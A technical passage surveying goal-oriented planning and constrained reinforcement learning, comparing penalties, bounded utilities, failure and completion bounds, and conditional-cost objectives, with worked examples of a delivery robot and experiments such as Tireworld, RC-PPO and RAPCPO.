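These results count against a finite penalty only if the designer wanted strict priority. Someone who considers a failure as bad as 10,000 steps of delay should want the long route on Map A, and on any other map should want the robot to accept at most 10,000 extra steps per failure avoided. This requires the designer to know the right value, which is difficult in practice.

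### A bounded utility of time

Freire and Delgado's own proposal, Goals with Utility-Based Semantics (GUBS), keeps a single objective but limits how much time can matter. It gives each run the utility:

U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and U = u(C) otherwise

C is the total cost of the run, and K is a constant reward for reaching the goal. The function u falls as the cost rises but stays between u_min and u_max. If K is greater than u_max − u_min, every successful run outranks every failed one, because even a very slow success scores at least u_min + K, which is more than u_max, the most a failure can score. A fixed step penalty cannot guarantee this for runs of unlimited length, because the total penalty eventually exceeds any reward for success.

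The guarantee concerns single runs, and an agent chooses between policies, which are gambles over runs. Freire and Delgado prove that a policy with a lower goal probability p′ can beat one with a higher probability p only if:

p′/p > K / (u_max − u_min + K)

With K just above u_max − u_min, the right-hand side is about one half, so the agent might still give up nearly half its chance of success for speed. A larger K prevents this. In their example, one policy reaches the goal with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000, and another with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. If u_max − u_min is 1, any K above 89 guarantees that the agent prefers the first policy, whatever the two costs are.

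A designer can therefore choose K before seeing the map. Crispino and colleagues call a criterion α-strong if it never prefers a policy whose goal probability is less than α times that of an alternative. Lexicographic criteria are 1-strong. They say that only GUBS and α-MCMP, among the criteria that trade success against cost, can guarantee whatever α the designer chooses, while the others guarantee only α = 0. At α = 0.998, the traveller may leave for the airport now or in two hours, but may not stay at home.

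To apply GUBS to the running example, let u(C) = 0.99^C, and treat a failed run as infinitely slow, so its u is 0. A policy's value is then its discounted goal probability plus K times its ordinary goal probability. The third map in the table is a hundred times the size of Map A.

| K | Map A | Map B | Third map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Long route | Short route | Detour |
| 10 | Long route | Long route | Detour |

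K = 10 is just large enough to guarantee that the short route is never preferred to the long one, however large the map. But on the third map, the robot takes the detour, which adds 7,000 steps and raises its chance of success by only 0.001. Even the long route takes 2,000 steps on that map, and u is already so close to zero that further delay hardly lowers it. Any bounded u must flatten out like this, so GUBS avoids the objection to strict priority on short and medium journeys but not on long ones.

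The same flattening makes the best action depend on the cost already spent. With this u, an agent that has spent C steps when it reaches a state values its options by:

0.99^C × (discounted goal probability from here) + K × (goal probability from here)

The first term shrinks as C grows, but the second does not. With K = 2 on Map B, a robot that reaches the fork without delay takes the short route. If a closed gate has already held it up for 83 steps or more, it takes the long route. This robot becomes more cautious when it is late, whereas the agent in Roche and colleagues' example switches to the gamble.

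Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, prove that with an exponential u such as this one, the best policy becomes lexicographic once the cost spent passes a certain threshold. It then maximises goal probability and uses the exponential utility only to break ties. The planner therefore needs to track cost only up to that threshold, which makes an exact solution possible. They found that storing a separate decision for many combinations of state and cost still took a lot of memory, and that simpler policies saved memory with a small loss in performance.

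### When failure means death

Kolobov and colleagues defend strict priority for cases such as their Everest expedition, where death has an infinite penalty. The detour on Map A seems absurd for a robot carrying parcels, but much less so if every failure kills a passenger. If a step takes one second, the detour delays each passenger by 70 seconds and saves one life for every 19 hours of delay. Most people would think that worthwhile. This is a reason for a large penalty, but not for an infinite one. Under an infinite penalty, it is also worth walking from the 20-metre point to the bridge in the river example, even though this prevents only one drowning for every million billion metres walked, which would take more than 20 million years at an ordinary pace.

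A large finite penalty can handle both cases. With a penalty of 500 million steps for a death, the robot on Map A takes the detour, and the person at the river walks about 17 metres and then swims. A lexicographic planner would also take the detour on Map A, but it would send the person to the bridge.

Another difficulty with the Everest example is that putting completion first is not the same as putting survival first. Suppose a storm threatens near the summit. Going on gives a 60% chance of reaching the top and a 40% chance of death, while turning back saves everyone but misses the goal. A planner that maximises goal probability goes on, because it ranks turning back no higher than dying. If survival came first, the expedition would never leave home, just as the robot on Map A would wait at the start.

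Treating death as infinitely bad therefore supports ranking completion first only when the agent has no safe way to give up. A drone carrying a patient over open sea is such a case if it can land only at its destination. If it could turn back safely, the designer would have to decide how much risk to the patient is acceptable to complete the journey.

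## Can the agent still profit from waiting or failing early?

Bounds and rankings separate time from success and failure, but the robot on Map A still has the same four policies. Waiting carries no risk of a crash, and crashing deliberately ends the run soonest. Whether the robot benefits from either depends on what the bound covers and how the planner counts the time of a failed run.

### Waiting under a failure bound

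On Map A, waiting becomes part of the best policy once the failure bound drops below 1%, the risk on the long route.

| Failure bound | Best policy | Goal probability | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Long route in 8/9 of runs, short route in 1/9 | 0.98 | 18.33 |
| 0.01 | Long route always | 0.99 | 20 |
| 0.005 | Long route in half of runs, waiting in half | 0.495 | 60 |
| 0 | Waiting always | 0 | 100 |

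Tightening the bound from 1% to 0.5% prevents 5 crashes per thousand runs but results in 495 fewer deliveries. Ranking failure avoidance first has the same effect as a bound of zero. The agent always waits, because waiting is the only policy without risk, and lower-ranked objectives such as completion or speed can't change that.

Removing the deadline does not make the robot move. A policy that ends every run, in success or in failure, fails at least 1% of the time, so any policy that keeps the failure rate within 0.5% must wait forever in some runs. These policies all have infinite expected time, so minimising expected time does not favour any of them.

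A completion bound keeps the agent from profiting by waiting, because a run spent waiting counts against it. It also shows the designer when a requirement can't be met. No policy on Map A satisfies a completion bound of 0.995, but one does satisfy a failure bound of 0.005, and the designer may notice only later that half the parcels never left.

Some standard formulations contain only the failure bound. Khonji defines a chance-constrained MDP as maximising expected utility while limiting the probability of failure, so only the utility gives the agent a reason to reach the goal. According to Roche and colleagues, the chance-constrained shortest-path problem of Hong and colleagues (2021) also limits only the chance of entering undesirable states. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) limits the probability that the task fails. This limit is a completion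 bound if running out of time counts as failure, and a failure bound if only crashes count.

The same gap appears in temporal logic. A robot satisfies "never enter a failure state" by standing still, so the formula also needs a clause that says "eventually reach the goal". Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, use a formula with four clauses for a robot in a grid:

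- Eventually visit square 27 or 34.
- After any visit to either of these, eventually visit square 37.
- After any visit to square 37, eventually visit square 42.
- Never enter square 32.

Only the first clause forces the robot to go anywhere. The second and third apply only after a visit that the robot could avoid, so without the first clause, a robot that stayed away from squares 27, 32, 34 and 37 would satisfy the whole formula.

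### Cycles that cost nothing

Zhang and colleagues found another way a planner can idle. Their planner minimises the expected maximum of the step costs, because they study tasks in which the worst single step matters more than the total, such as driving through narrow gaps where one bad step can end the run. Once a robot has taken a step with a cost of 20, further steps with costs of 20 or less leave its maximum unchanged. If the only way to the goal includes a step with a cost of 30, the robot scores better by circling forever on steps with costs of 20 or less.

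Every step in this model has a positive cost. Positive step costs were enough to rule out endless loops in Teichteil-Königsbuch's algorithm when costs were summed, but repeating the same steps does not increase a maximum. Standing still on Map A also adds nothing to the failure cost.

Zhang and colleagues address this by limiting the run to a set number of steps and adding a large penalty if the robot has not reached the goal by then. The planner adds the steps remaining and the maximum cost so far to the state. In their test grid, most squares have a cost of 20, and the robot must pass through one of two gateways, with costs of 90 and 30. With a limit of 200 steps and a penalty of a million, it went through the lower-cost gateway. In the run they print, it passed back and forth through that gateway several times, which did not raise its maximum cost. Their full method ranks the sum of costs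 second, which discourages such detours.

This fix depends on the penalty. Map A also has a time limit, but the robot still waits there under a tight failure bound. In the grid, avoiding the lower-cost gateway would lower the maximum by 10, so with a penalty of a million, even an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of missing the time limit cancels the gain. In effect, the designer treats running out of time as a severe failure.

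### Crashing to stop the clock

Waiting uses up time to avoid failure. A robot can also do the reverse, if the planner stops counting time when a run fails.

Suppose rubble blocks the short route on Map A and the failure bound is 2%. The long route uses only half of the permitted risk. To minimise its average time, the robot spends the other half on deliberate crashes. If it crashes in a fraction k of runs and takes the long route in the rest, the bound requires:

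0.01 × (1 − k) + k ≤ 0.02

The largest permitted k is 1/99, which shortens the average run from 20 steps to 19.81. The robot fails twice as often as it needs to, and no parcel arrives any sooner. A completion bound of 0.98 doesn't prevent this, because the policy reaches the goal in exactly 98% of runs.

When the short route is open, switching to it from the long route saves the robot 167 steps per extra failure, while crashing on purpose saves only about 19. The robot therefore does better to use its spare risk on the short route. The incentive to crash appears on maps where the agent has no useful way to trade risk for speed. It also grows with the length of the trip. On Map B, again without the short route, the same lottery saves two steps per run.

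An agent does not have to crash on purpose to benefit from cheap failures. Roche and colleagues give an example in which it chooses between two actions:

| Action | Goal probability | Cost if it succeeds | Cost if it fails | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 20 | none | 20 |
| Risky | 0.4 | 25 | 5, plus a penalty of 10 | 19 |

The risky action fails more often and costs more when it succeeds. It still has the lower expected cost because its failures come early. It succeeds with probability 0.4 at a cost of 25 and fails with probability 0.6 at a cost of 15, so its expected cost is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15 = 19. Roche and colleagues call this a failure-seeking bias. A completion bound of 0.9 would limit the risky action to one run in six, but a planner that minimised expected cost would still use it that often.

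Any penalty above 11.7 makes the safe action preferable in this example. In general, though, the designer must again choose a penalty. Roche and colleagues observe that a small penalty leaves the bias in place, while a very large one makes the planner maximise safety regardless of the bound the operator has set.

### Counting only successful runs

Roche and colleagues' remedy is to leave failed runs out of the average by minimising the conditional cost under a completion bound. Their example then compares costs of 25 and 20, and the safe action wins without any penalty. On Map A with the short route blocked, the conditional time is 20 whether or not the robot crashes in one run out of 99, so crashing neither improves nor worsens its result. The two policies therefore tie under a completion bound of 0.98, and the designer needs a further rule, such as preferring the higher goal probability,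 to exclude the crashes.

The conditional cost is a poor objective without a completion bound. In *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights*, Piribauer and Baier (2019) warn that an agent that maximises a conditional average may reach the goal very rarely. In one of their examples, the agent can stop at the goal at any time or gamble, which raises its total by 1 or lowers it by 2 with equal probability. If it stops only when its total reaches k, its conditional average is k, however large k is. The chance of reaching k is about 0.618^k, so an agent that waits for a total of 10 reaches the goal in about 0.8% of runs.

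A failure bound does not stop the agent from profiting by waiting. On Map A with a failure bound of 0.005, the robot can take the short route in 5% of runs and wait in the other 95%. Its conditional time is then only 5 steps, but it reaches the goal in just 4.5% of runs. With ordinary expected time as the objective, it would reach the goal in 49.5% of runs.

### Why the time already spent matters

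In an ordinary shortest-path problem, an agent can ignore the time it has already spent, because that time is the same whatever it does next. The conditional cost changes this. It is a ratio:

conditional cost = (expected cost, counting failed runs as 0) / (goal probability)

If a run has already cost c, its expected contribution to the top of the ratio is:

c × (chance of success from here) + (expected further cost, counting failures as 0)

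The accumulated cost is now multiplied by the chance of success, which depends on the agent's next action. Roche and colleagues prove that the agent needs to know only its current state and accumulated cost to act optimally, and that policies that ignore the accumulated cost can be suboptimal. The agent described earlier, which makes three cautious attempts and then gambles, is an example from this proof.

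*Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that the best policy for a conditional average may need to keep track of the reward accumulated so far. It also showed that, as in Haviv's example, the best choice in one state can depend on a part of the model that the agent can no longer reach.

The ratio also rules out the linear program used for ordinary constrained MDPs. Roche and colleagues assume that costs are whole numbers and that each run has a fixed budget, such as a battery charge or a deadline. A run that exceeds the budget counts as a failure. Their algorithm has four parts:

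1. Add the cost spent so far to the state. Because this cost rises at every step, the agent can never return to the same extended state, so the planner can work backwards from the end.
2. Guess a value λ for the best conditional cost. Minimise (cost of successful runs) − λ × (goal probability), then replace λ by the conditional cost of the resulting policy, and repeat until λ stops changing. This is Dinkelbach's method for minimising a ratio.
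3. Within each round, add a multiplier μ for the completion bound and adjust it until the policy meets the bound.
4. For each pair of values, set Λ = λ + μ. Charge the agent C − Λ if it reaches the goal at a total cost of C, and 0 if it fails. Then find the policy with the lowest expected charge.

The result mixes at most two deterministic policies. On Map A with a completion bound of 0.98, the mixture is again eight long trips to one short one. The conditional time λ is 18.5 steps and the multiplier μ is 151.5, so Λ is 170.

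### The experiments with tyres and rivers

Roche and colleagues tested the method on 16 problems with at least 1,000 states each. Nine were versions of Triangle Tireworld, in which a car crosses a triangular network of roads and may get a flat tyre after each move. The border roads are longer but have spare tyres. Spares are missing or rare in the interior, and a flat tyre without a spare is a dead end. The other seven were grid versions of Freire and Delgado's river problem.

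They compared the method with S3P and with a constrained MDP that minimised expected cost under the same completion bound, with a penalty of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 for a dead end. For each of 20 completion bounds, they kept whichever penalty gave the lowest conditional cost. The next table shows how much each method reduced conditional cost relative to S3P.

| Problems | Constrained MDP, average | Roche and colleagues, average | Roche and colleagues, largest |
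|---|---|---|---|
| Tireworld, nine versions | 0–7% | 10–23% | 60% |
| River, six versions | 30–40% | 42–50% | 61% |
| River, 35 by 35 squares, strongest current | 0% | 23% | 45% |

The paper's text reports average gains of 42% to 50% on the river problems, but the last row of its results table is an exception. The new method solved every problem in under five seconds, whereas the constrained MDP took up to 51 seconds.

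The penalty can override the operator's minimum goal probability, as one Tireworld problem shows. With a penalty of 100, the constrained MDP always reached the goal, whatever the minimum. With a penalty of 50, it reached the goal about 94% of the time even when the minimum was 15%. Its goal probability followed the minimum only with penalties of 5 and 20.

The size of the gains calls for some caution because the averages cover 20 evenly spaced completion bounds, including many that few operators would choose. In the same Tireworld problem, with a required goal probability of 2%, the new method had a conditional cost of 28.4, compared with 39.8 for the constrained MDP and 47.1 for S3P. The 40% reduction from S3P is the largest reported for that problem, but the policy that achieves it fails in 98% of runs.

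Roche and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may seem unfair, because neither of the methods they compare against minimises the conditional cost, but they know of no existing planner that does. The constrained MDP also did not track the cost already incurred, so the experiments do not show how much of the gain came from the new objective and how much from the extra information.

### Late runs that gain by failing

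Leaving failures out of the average removes the reward for failing early but creates a reward for failing late. This is an inference from the algorithm's final charge, and Roche and colleagues do not discuss it in the main text of their paper.

The agent's loss is C − Λ if it succeeds, where C is the run's total cost, and 0 if it fails. The planner minimises the expected loss. Once a run's cost exceeds Λ, any later success gives a positive loss, so the agent does better to fail. A planner that can predict the delay will make the agent give up even sooner.

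For example, suppose a robot has a perfectly safe trip with a gate on the way. In 95% of runs the gate is open and the trip takes 20 steps. In the other 5% the gate is closed and the robot has to go around it, so the trip takes 80 steps, still within the deadline of 100. The robot can complete every trip, in an average of 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 80 = 23 steps.

Under a completion bound of 0.98, it can lower the conditional time by giving up on two closed gates out of five:

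(0.95 × 20 + 0.03 × 80) / 0.98 = 21.8 steps

Under a bound of 0.95, the robot gives up at every closed gate, and its conditional time falls to 20. It doesn't have to crash to fail. A run that exceeds the budget counts as a failure with a charge of 0, so the robot can stand in front of the gate until time runs out, even though the objective was designed to stop agents from seeking failure.

Baier and colleagues' example mirrors this behaviour, with rewards in place of costs. Half of all runs reach the goal with a reward of, say, 10. In the other half, the agent can finish at once with a reward of 0, or it can gamble, with a 50% chance of gaining 1 and a 50% chance of failing. If it always finishes at once, every run succeeds and the conditional average is 5. The policy that maximises this average gambles 12 times before finishing, which almost always ends in failure. The goal probability falls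 to about one half, but the conditional average rises to just over 10 because it excludes failed runs, which now include nearly all the low-reward ones.

The completion bound limits how often the agent can fail. An operator who asks for 98% completion gets it and may not mind which runs make up the other 2%, but would probably expect those failures to be accidents. In Roche and colleagues' experiments, the goal probability stayed close to the required minimum at every setting, so the planner used nearly all the failure it was allowed. Some of that failure came from taking shorter, riskier routes, as intended. The published averages do not show how much came from abandoning slow runs.

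The loophole does not always exist. On Map A with a bound of 0.98, Λ is 170 and no run lasts longer than 100 steps, so every success is worth having. The operator can also remove the loophole by setting the completion bound at the highest achievable goal probability, but this turns the problem into S3P, where a tiny gain in the probability of success again justifies any delay.

### Letting the clock run on

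A simpler counting rule removes the reward for failing at any point in a run. The planner keeps the clock running after a failure until the deadline T, so every failed run counts as T steps. The expected time becomes:

(expected time, counting failed runs as 0) + T × (1 − goal probability)

Apart from the constant T, this is Roche and colleagues' final charge with Λ equal to the deadline. No run can take longer than the deadline, so none can gain by failing. A completion bound can only raise the effective Λ.

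With a deadline of 100, giving up on two closed gates out of five now raises the average from 23 steps to 23.4. On Map A without the short route, crashing in one run out of 99 raises the average from 20.8 to 21.6. Preventing waiting still requires a completion bound, because a tight failure bound may leave the robot no other permitted choice.

This rule makes the deadline the penalty for failure. Without a completion bound, the robot on Map A would take the short route if the deadline were below 170 steps and the long route if it were above. The bound keeps the probability of reaching the goal acceptable in either case, so the designer doesn't have to rely on the deadline for safety. The rule suits a delivery company better than the operator of Roche and colleagues' firefighting drones, who has no use for an average that includes failed flights.

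*Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) instead maximises a utility that includes a reward for reaching the goal, and derives a value of that reward large enough to guarantee the required goal probability. The work builds on GUBS, a utility-based criterion. In GUBS, if the goal reward makes every success worth more than every failure, an agent that is running late also gains nothing by failing.

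The table compares the counting rules for tasks with a deadline. "Open" means the agent can improve its score, or meet its bound, by behaving this way. The entries for completion bounds assume the bound is below the highest achievable goal probability.

| How the planner counts time | Requirement | Waiting from the start | Crashing at the start | Giving up when late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock stops at failure | Failure bound | Open | Open | Open |
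| Clock stops at failure | Completion bound | Closed | Open | Open |
| Clock stops at failure | Failure avoidance ranked first | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Successful runs only | Failure bound | Open | No gain or loss | Open |
| Successful runs only | Completion bound | No gain or loss | No gain or loss | Open |
| Clock runs to the deadline | Failure bound | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Clock runs to the deadline | Completion bound | Closed | Closed | Closed |
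| Any of these | Completion ranked first | Closed | Closed | Closed |

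## Do constrained learning algorithms reach the goal quickly and safely?

So far, the robot on Map A has known the length and risk of every route before setting off. A learning agent has to discover these by trial and error, and many constrained learners must also find the right multiplier from the same experience. Strong duality guarantees that a suitable multiplier exists, but not that a learner will find it or that the policy will be good when training stops.

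### Learning the policy and the multiplier together

A standard constrained learner alternates between two updates. It first collects runs and adjusts the policy to lower the number of steps plus λ times the failure rate, with the multiplier λ held fixed. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this. It then compares the measured failure rate with the limit δ and adjusts the multiplier:

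new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + α × (measured failure rate − δ)

The step size α sets how fast the multiplier changes. The penalty for failure rises when the failure rate is above the limit and falls when it is below.

In the earlier example of Map A with a 2% limit, this rule (with α = 1) raised λ by 0.08 after each short trip and lowered it by 0.01 after each long one, and the robot switched routes as soon as λ crossed 166.7. But a learner needs practice before its behaviour changes. If each switch takes another 1,000 runs, λ climbs 80 units too high before the robot leaves the short route, and then takes 8,000 runs on the long route to fall back to 166.7. Training settles into a cycle of 1,125 runs on the short route and 9,000 on the long one. The failure rate over a full cycle is exactly 2%, but a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets one that fails in either 10%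 or 1% of runs, depending on when training stopped.

The multiplier can also stop an untrained robot from practising. Suppose the robot takes 20 steps per attempt and crashes in half of its attempts. Driving then scores 20 + 0.48λ and waiting scores 100 − 0.02λ, so waiting is better once λ exceeds 160. For a skilled robot, waiting is better only above 8,000. The correct multiplier for the finished policy, 166.7, is thus high enough to keep the untrained robot at the start. The multiplier reaches 160 after about 330 runs and stays near that value. The robot then attempts the trip about once in 25 runs, just often enough to crash in 2% of all runs. Knox and colleagues described the same trap for a fixed collision penalty.

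Delays in measurement cause overshoot too. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained agents to navigate in video-game environments. In preliminary experiments, they updated the multipliers very often, using large samples that included many actions from older versions of the policy. The multipliers overshot and had trouble settling. In their main test environment, they therefore updated the multipliers only every 2,000 steps, using data from just the latest 2,000 steps, while they updated the policy every 200 steps.

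Roy and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent takes a long time to satisfy a constraint. For 7.5 million steps, they required the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and then replaced this with a feasible limit for 2.5 million steps. When they used ordinary multipliers, the multiplier for the impossible constraint kept growing, the agent's value estimates diverged, and its performance collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the weights on the reward and constraints so that they always add up to 1.

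Trust-region methods, such as Constrained Policy Optimization, restrict how far each update can move the policy and choose updates predicted to stay within the constraint limit. Methods such as Sauté add the unused part of that limit to the state, so the agent can base its actions on it.

### A constraint check that never settles

Learning can oscillate even when every probability is exact. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) gives an example in which the agent minimises discounted path length under a limit on the probability of failure.

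Two squares lie between a failure state on the left and a goal on the right. In the left square, the agent chooses a direction and moves that way with probability 0.7 or the opposite way with probability 0.3. In the right square, it has no choice, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 or returns to the left square with probability 0.7. Choosing left ends the run sooner, after 1.6 steps on average instead of 3.3, because it usually leads straight to failure. The limit on the failure probability is 0.85, which is far too lax for a real robot but makes the problem easy to see.

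| Policy after the next move | Failure probability if the next move is left | Failure probability if the next move is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose left | 0.886 | 0.734 |
| Always choose right | 0.824 | 0.588 |

Suppose the agent starts by always choosing right. A single move left would give a failure probability of 0.824, which is within the limit, so the agent switches to always choosing left. That raises the probability to 0.886, which is over the limit, so it switches back. A single move left then looks safe again, and the cycle repeats forever. Local slack has the same flaw, because each check assumes the agent will act cautiously later, but the agent then stops doing so.

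A policy that chose between the moves at random could meet the limit exactly. Lee and colleagues require a deterministic policy because it is easier to explain, and they propose an algorithm with recursive constraints to find one that is optimal from every state. They also warn that a lucky choice of training settings can make the oscillation look like ordinary random variation, particularly when neural networks estimate the values.

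### Limits on how often things happen

Roy and colleagues wanted designers to specify behaviour directly instead of tuning reward weights. In their first environment, the Arena, an agent had to reach a green tile. The designer could also require it to look at a marker at least 90% of the time, and to spend at most 1% of the time in lava and at most 1% with too little energy. The main reward was 1 for reaching the tile plus a small reward for getting closer. There was no step penalty, so only discounting made arriving sooner worth more.

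To see how hard it is to get this behaviour from penalties, they tried seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. Each combination of weights needed its own training run of 3 million steps.

| Requirements | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well at the task |
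| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well at the task |

A finer search might have found suitable weights for all three. But each added requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven, and the proportion of useful results shrank.

With adjustable multipliers, the agent solved the task under each of five requirements separately, including limits on its speed and on the time it spent off the ground. When Roy and colleagues imposed all five together, the agent met every limit but never learned to reach the tile, settling instead on what they called "a trivial behavior".

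This inactivity has a different cause from waiting under a tight failure bound on Map A, where no policy that always set off could meet the bound. Later training showed that a policy in the Arena could meet all five limits and reach the tile. The agent could not easily learn such a policy because its first attempts at the task broke the limits. The rescaled multipliers made this harder, since large weights on the constraints left almost no weight for the main reward.

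Roy and colleagues solved the problem by adding a completion bound, a constraint that required the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The constraint's multiplier grows as long as the agent falls short of that rate, so the incentive to reach the goal can become as strong as the incentive to respect the other limits. With this constraint, the agent eventually reached the goal and satisfied all five limits.

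A success constraint on its own gives little guidance to an agent that has never reached the goal. A bootstrap constraint addresses this by also using the success constraint's multiplier to increase the weight on the main reward, which the agent receives for every bit of progress. This made learning much faster. The same method worked in a larger environment with buildings, uneven ground and jump pads. After up to 50 million training steps there, the agent met four limits and completed the task, for which the required success rate was 80%.

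The limits apply to the proportion of time steps, not to the probability of failure in a run. An agent that spends one step in lava in every 100-step run still meets the 1% limit. In principle, such a limit can also encourage delay, because one step in lava is 5% of a 20-step run but only 1% if the agent stands around for another 80 steps before reaching the goal. For hazards that should never happen twice in a run, a designer would need the first-entry cost described earlier.

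### Treating cost as a budget

Adding a completion bound fixed Roy and colleagues' agent, but its main objective was still a reward for reaching the goal. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) makes reaching the goal safely the constraint and leaves cost as the only objective. Its method, RC-PPO, assumes a deterministic system, so a given policy from a given start either always succeeds or always fails.

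RC-PPO adds to the state a flag that records whether the agent has ever entered an unsafe region and a cost budget, z, that falls by the cost of each action. The agent succeeds only if it reaches the goal with the flag clear and z at zero or above. This turns a problem with an objective and two constraints into a yes-or-no question of whether the agent can reach the goal safely from its current state with the remaining budget.

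In the first phase of training, the agent practises with budgets drawn at random from a range, so that it learns one policy that adapts to its budget. In the second, the algorithm uses binary search to look for the smallest budget with which the agent can still succeed. On a deterministic map where the quickest safe route takes 20 steps and each step costs 1, a budget of 19 would fail and a budget of 20 would succeed. Waiting and crashing would fail with any budget, so neither could become the best policy.

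So and colleagues tested RC-PPO on six simulated tasks, including swinging a pendulum upright, flying a quadcopter in wind, and controlling two legged bodies, Hopper and HalfCheetah, with added obstacles. The costs measured control effort or energy. Most of the comparison methods rewarded the agent for reaching the goal and either subtracted cost with a fixed weight or limited it with a constraint. These methods rarely reached the goal when that was the only reward. With an extra reward for progress, the best of them reached it about as often as RC-PPO, but RC-PPO's cumulative cost was up to 57% lower.

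The pendulum results show both the advantage and its limits. PPO and SAC are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, used here with a fixed weight on cost. RESPO is a constrained method that prioritizes safety where it predicts a failure. The costs are what the paper calls "additional cumulative cost", so their ratios may not match the headline figure.

| Method | Runs that reach the goal | Cost without noise | Cost with large noise |
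|---|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | 100% | 35.3 | 132.9 |
| RESPO | 100% | 92.0 | 179.2 |
| PPO, cost weight 0.1 | 100% | 97.7 | 150.2 |
| PPO, cost weight 10 | 31% | not reported | not reported |
| SAC, cost weight 10 | 21% | not reported | not reported |

A heavy weight on energy made agents give up on the goal in most runs, much as Kwiatkowski and colleagues' pedestrians stood still. RC-PPO, which uses no such weight, avoided this. But when the researchers added large random disturbances to its actions, its energy savings over the next most efficient method fell from 62% to 12%. The pendulum task has no unsafe region, so these figures concern energy and completion but not safety.

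The cost limits for the constrained methods call for some caution. So and colleagues set them at one tenth, one third and the whole of RC-PPO's average cost. Discounting aside, the two tighter limits were far below the cost RC-PPO achieved, and few policies that reached the goal could have met them.

To check whether better weights would close the gap, So and colleagues ran a grid search with PPO. They varied the goal reward from 2 to 20,000, the weight on cost from 0.1 to 10, and a fixed penalty for every step outside the goal from 1 to 10,000. No combination matched RC-PPO's balance of reach rate and cost. This tests step penalties directly, though it measures energy instead of time. Every combination included a step penalty, so none minimized energy alone, and part of the gap may come from rewarding the agent for speed.

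They also argue from theory that weighted sums can miss the best policy. In their example, an agent starts at A or B with equal probability:

| Start and action | Result | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | Goal 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A, right | Goal 2 | 20 | 20 |
| B, left | Goal 3 | 30 | 20 |
| B, right | No goal | 0 | 0 |

The lowest-cost way to reach a goal from both starts, A and B, is always to go left. If the agent maximises reward minus w times cost, it goes left from A only if w is above 1 and left from B only if w is below 2/3, so no single value of w makes it go left from both.

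The example depends on giving the higher-cost goal at A a larger reward. If every goal had a reward of 20, the agent would go left from A at any positive weight, and left from both starts at any weight below 2/3. Contrary to So and colleagues' claim that a designer must know the best policy in advance to repair the rewards, equal rewards require only a rough upper limit on the cost of reaching a goal. This agrees with Kolobov and colleagues' result that a large enough finite penalty for missing the goal works in any one task. The stronger argument for RC-PPO is practical, because it finds the lowest workable budget for each start without a search over weights.

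When the goal is out of reach, RC-PPO can give the same value to a policy that stops harmlessly and one that crashes, because both have failed. It also assumes a deterministic system, which rules out domain randomisation, a common way to prepare robots for the real world by varying the simulated physics during training.

### Requiring a probability of success

In a random environment, the agent cannot guarantee success, so the constraint has to be a minimum probability of reaching the goal. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) minimises expected cost while requiring this probability to be at least p. Where that is impossible, the agent should raise the probability instead. The paper's method, RAPCPO, uses a "reach-avoid probability certificate", a number that provably never exceeds the true probability of reaching the goal, so a policy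 meets the constraint if its certificate is at least p.

The simplest certificate is a discounted goal probability. It is 1 at the goal, 0 in an unsafe state, and γ times its expected value at the next step everywhere else. A success after T steps therefore counts as γ^T, which is at most 1, so the certificate never exceeds the true probability.

The understatement grows with distance. With γ = 0.999, the certificate for the long route is 0.97 on Map A and 0.81 on Map B, although the true probability is 0.99 on both. A completion bound of 0.9 would wrongly reject the route on Map B. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average of γ to the power T over successful runs:

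corrected estimate = certificate / (average of γ^T over successful runs)

On Map B, that average is 0.819, and 0.81/0.819 gives back 0.99. But the learner has to estimate the average from its own successful runs, and an estimate of 0.75 would give 1.08, which is too high to be a probability. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected estimate is not a certified bound. RAPCPO uses it to choose its policies, so whether they meet the bound has to be tested by experiment.

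The simple certificate also gives an agent almost nothing to learn from until it reaches the goal. RAPCPO's version adds a signal that varies with the agent's state, such as its distance from the goal. With the same amount of training, this raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 32% to 94% on Hopper and from 44% to 80% on HalfCheetah.

RAPCPO has no multiplier that could overshoot. In states where the corrected estimate is at least p, each update is designed to lower the cost and raise the goal probability together, and it removes the parts of the two changes that conflict. In all other states, it is designed only to raise the goal probability.

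Pan and colleagues set p to 0.5 and tested five tasks similar to those of So and colleagues, adding random noise to the actions on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The learned policies reached the goal in 78% to 94% of runs on the four tasks with reported rates, well above the bound. With equal training, RC-PPO reached the goal in 62% of runs on PointGoal, a navigation task, compared with 78% for RAPCPO. On FixedWing, a simulated aircraft, the rates were 74% and 89%. Both tasks were deterministic, as RC-PPO assumes. The test comes from a team with a competing method, but it shows that a learner can fail to reach the goal even when reaching it is a hard constraint.

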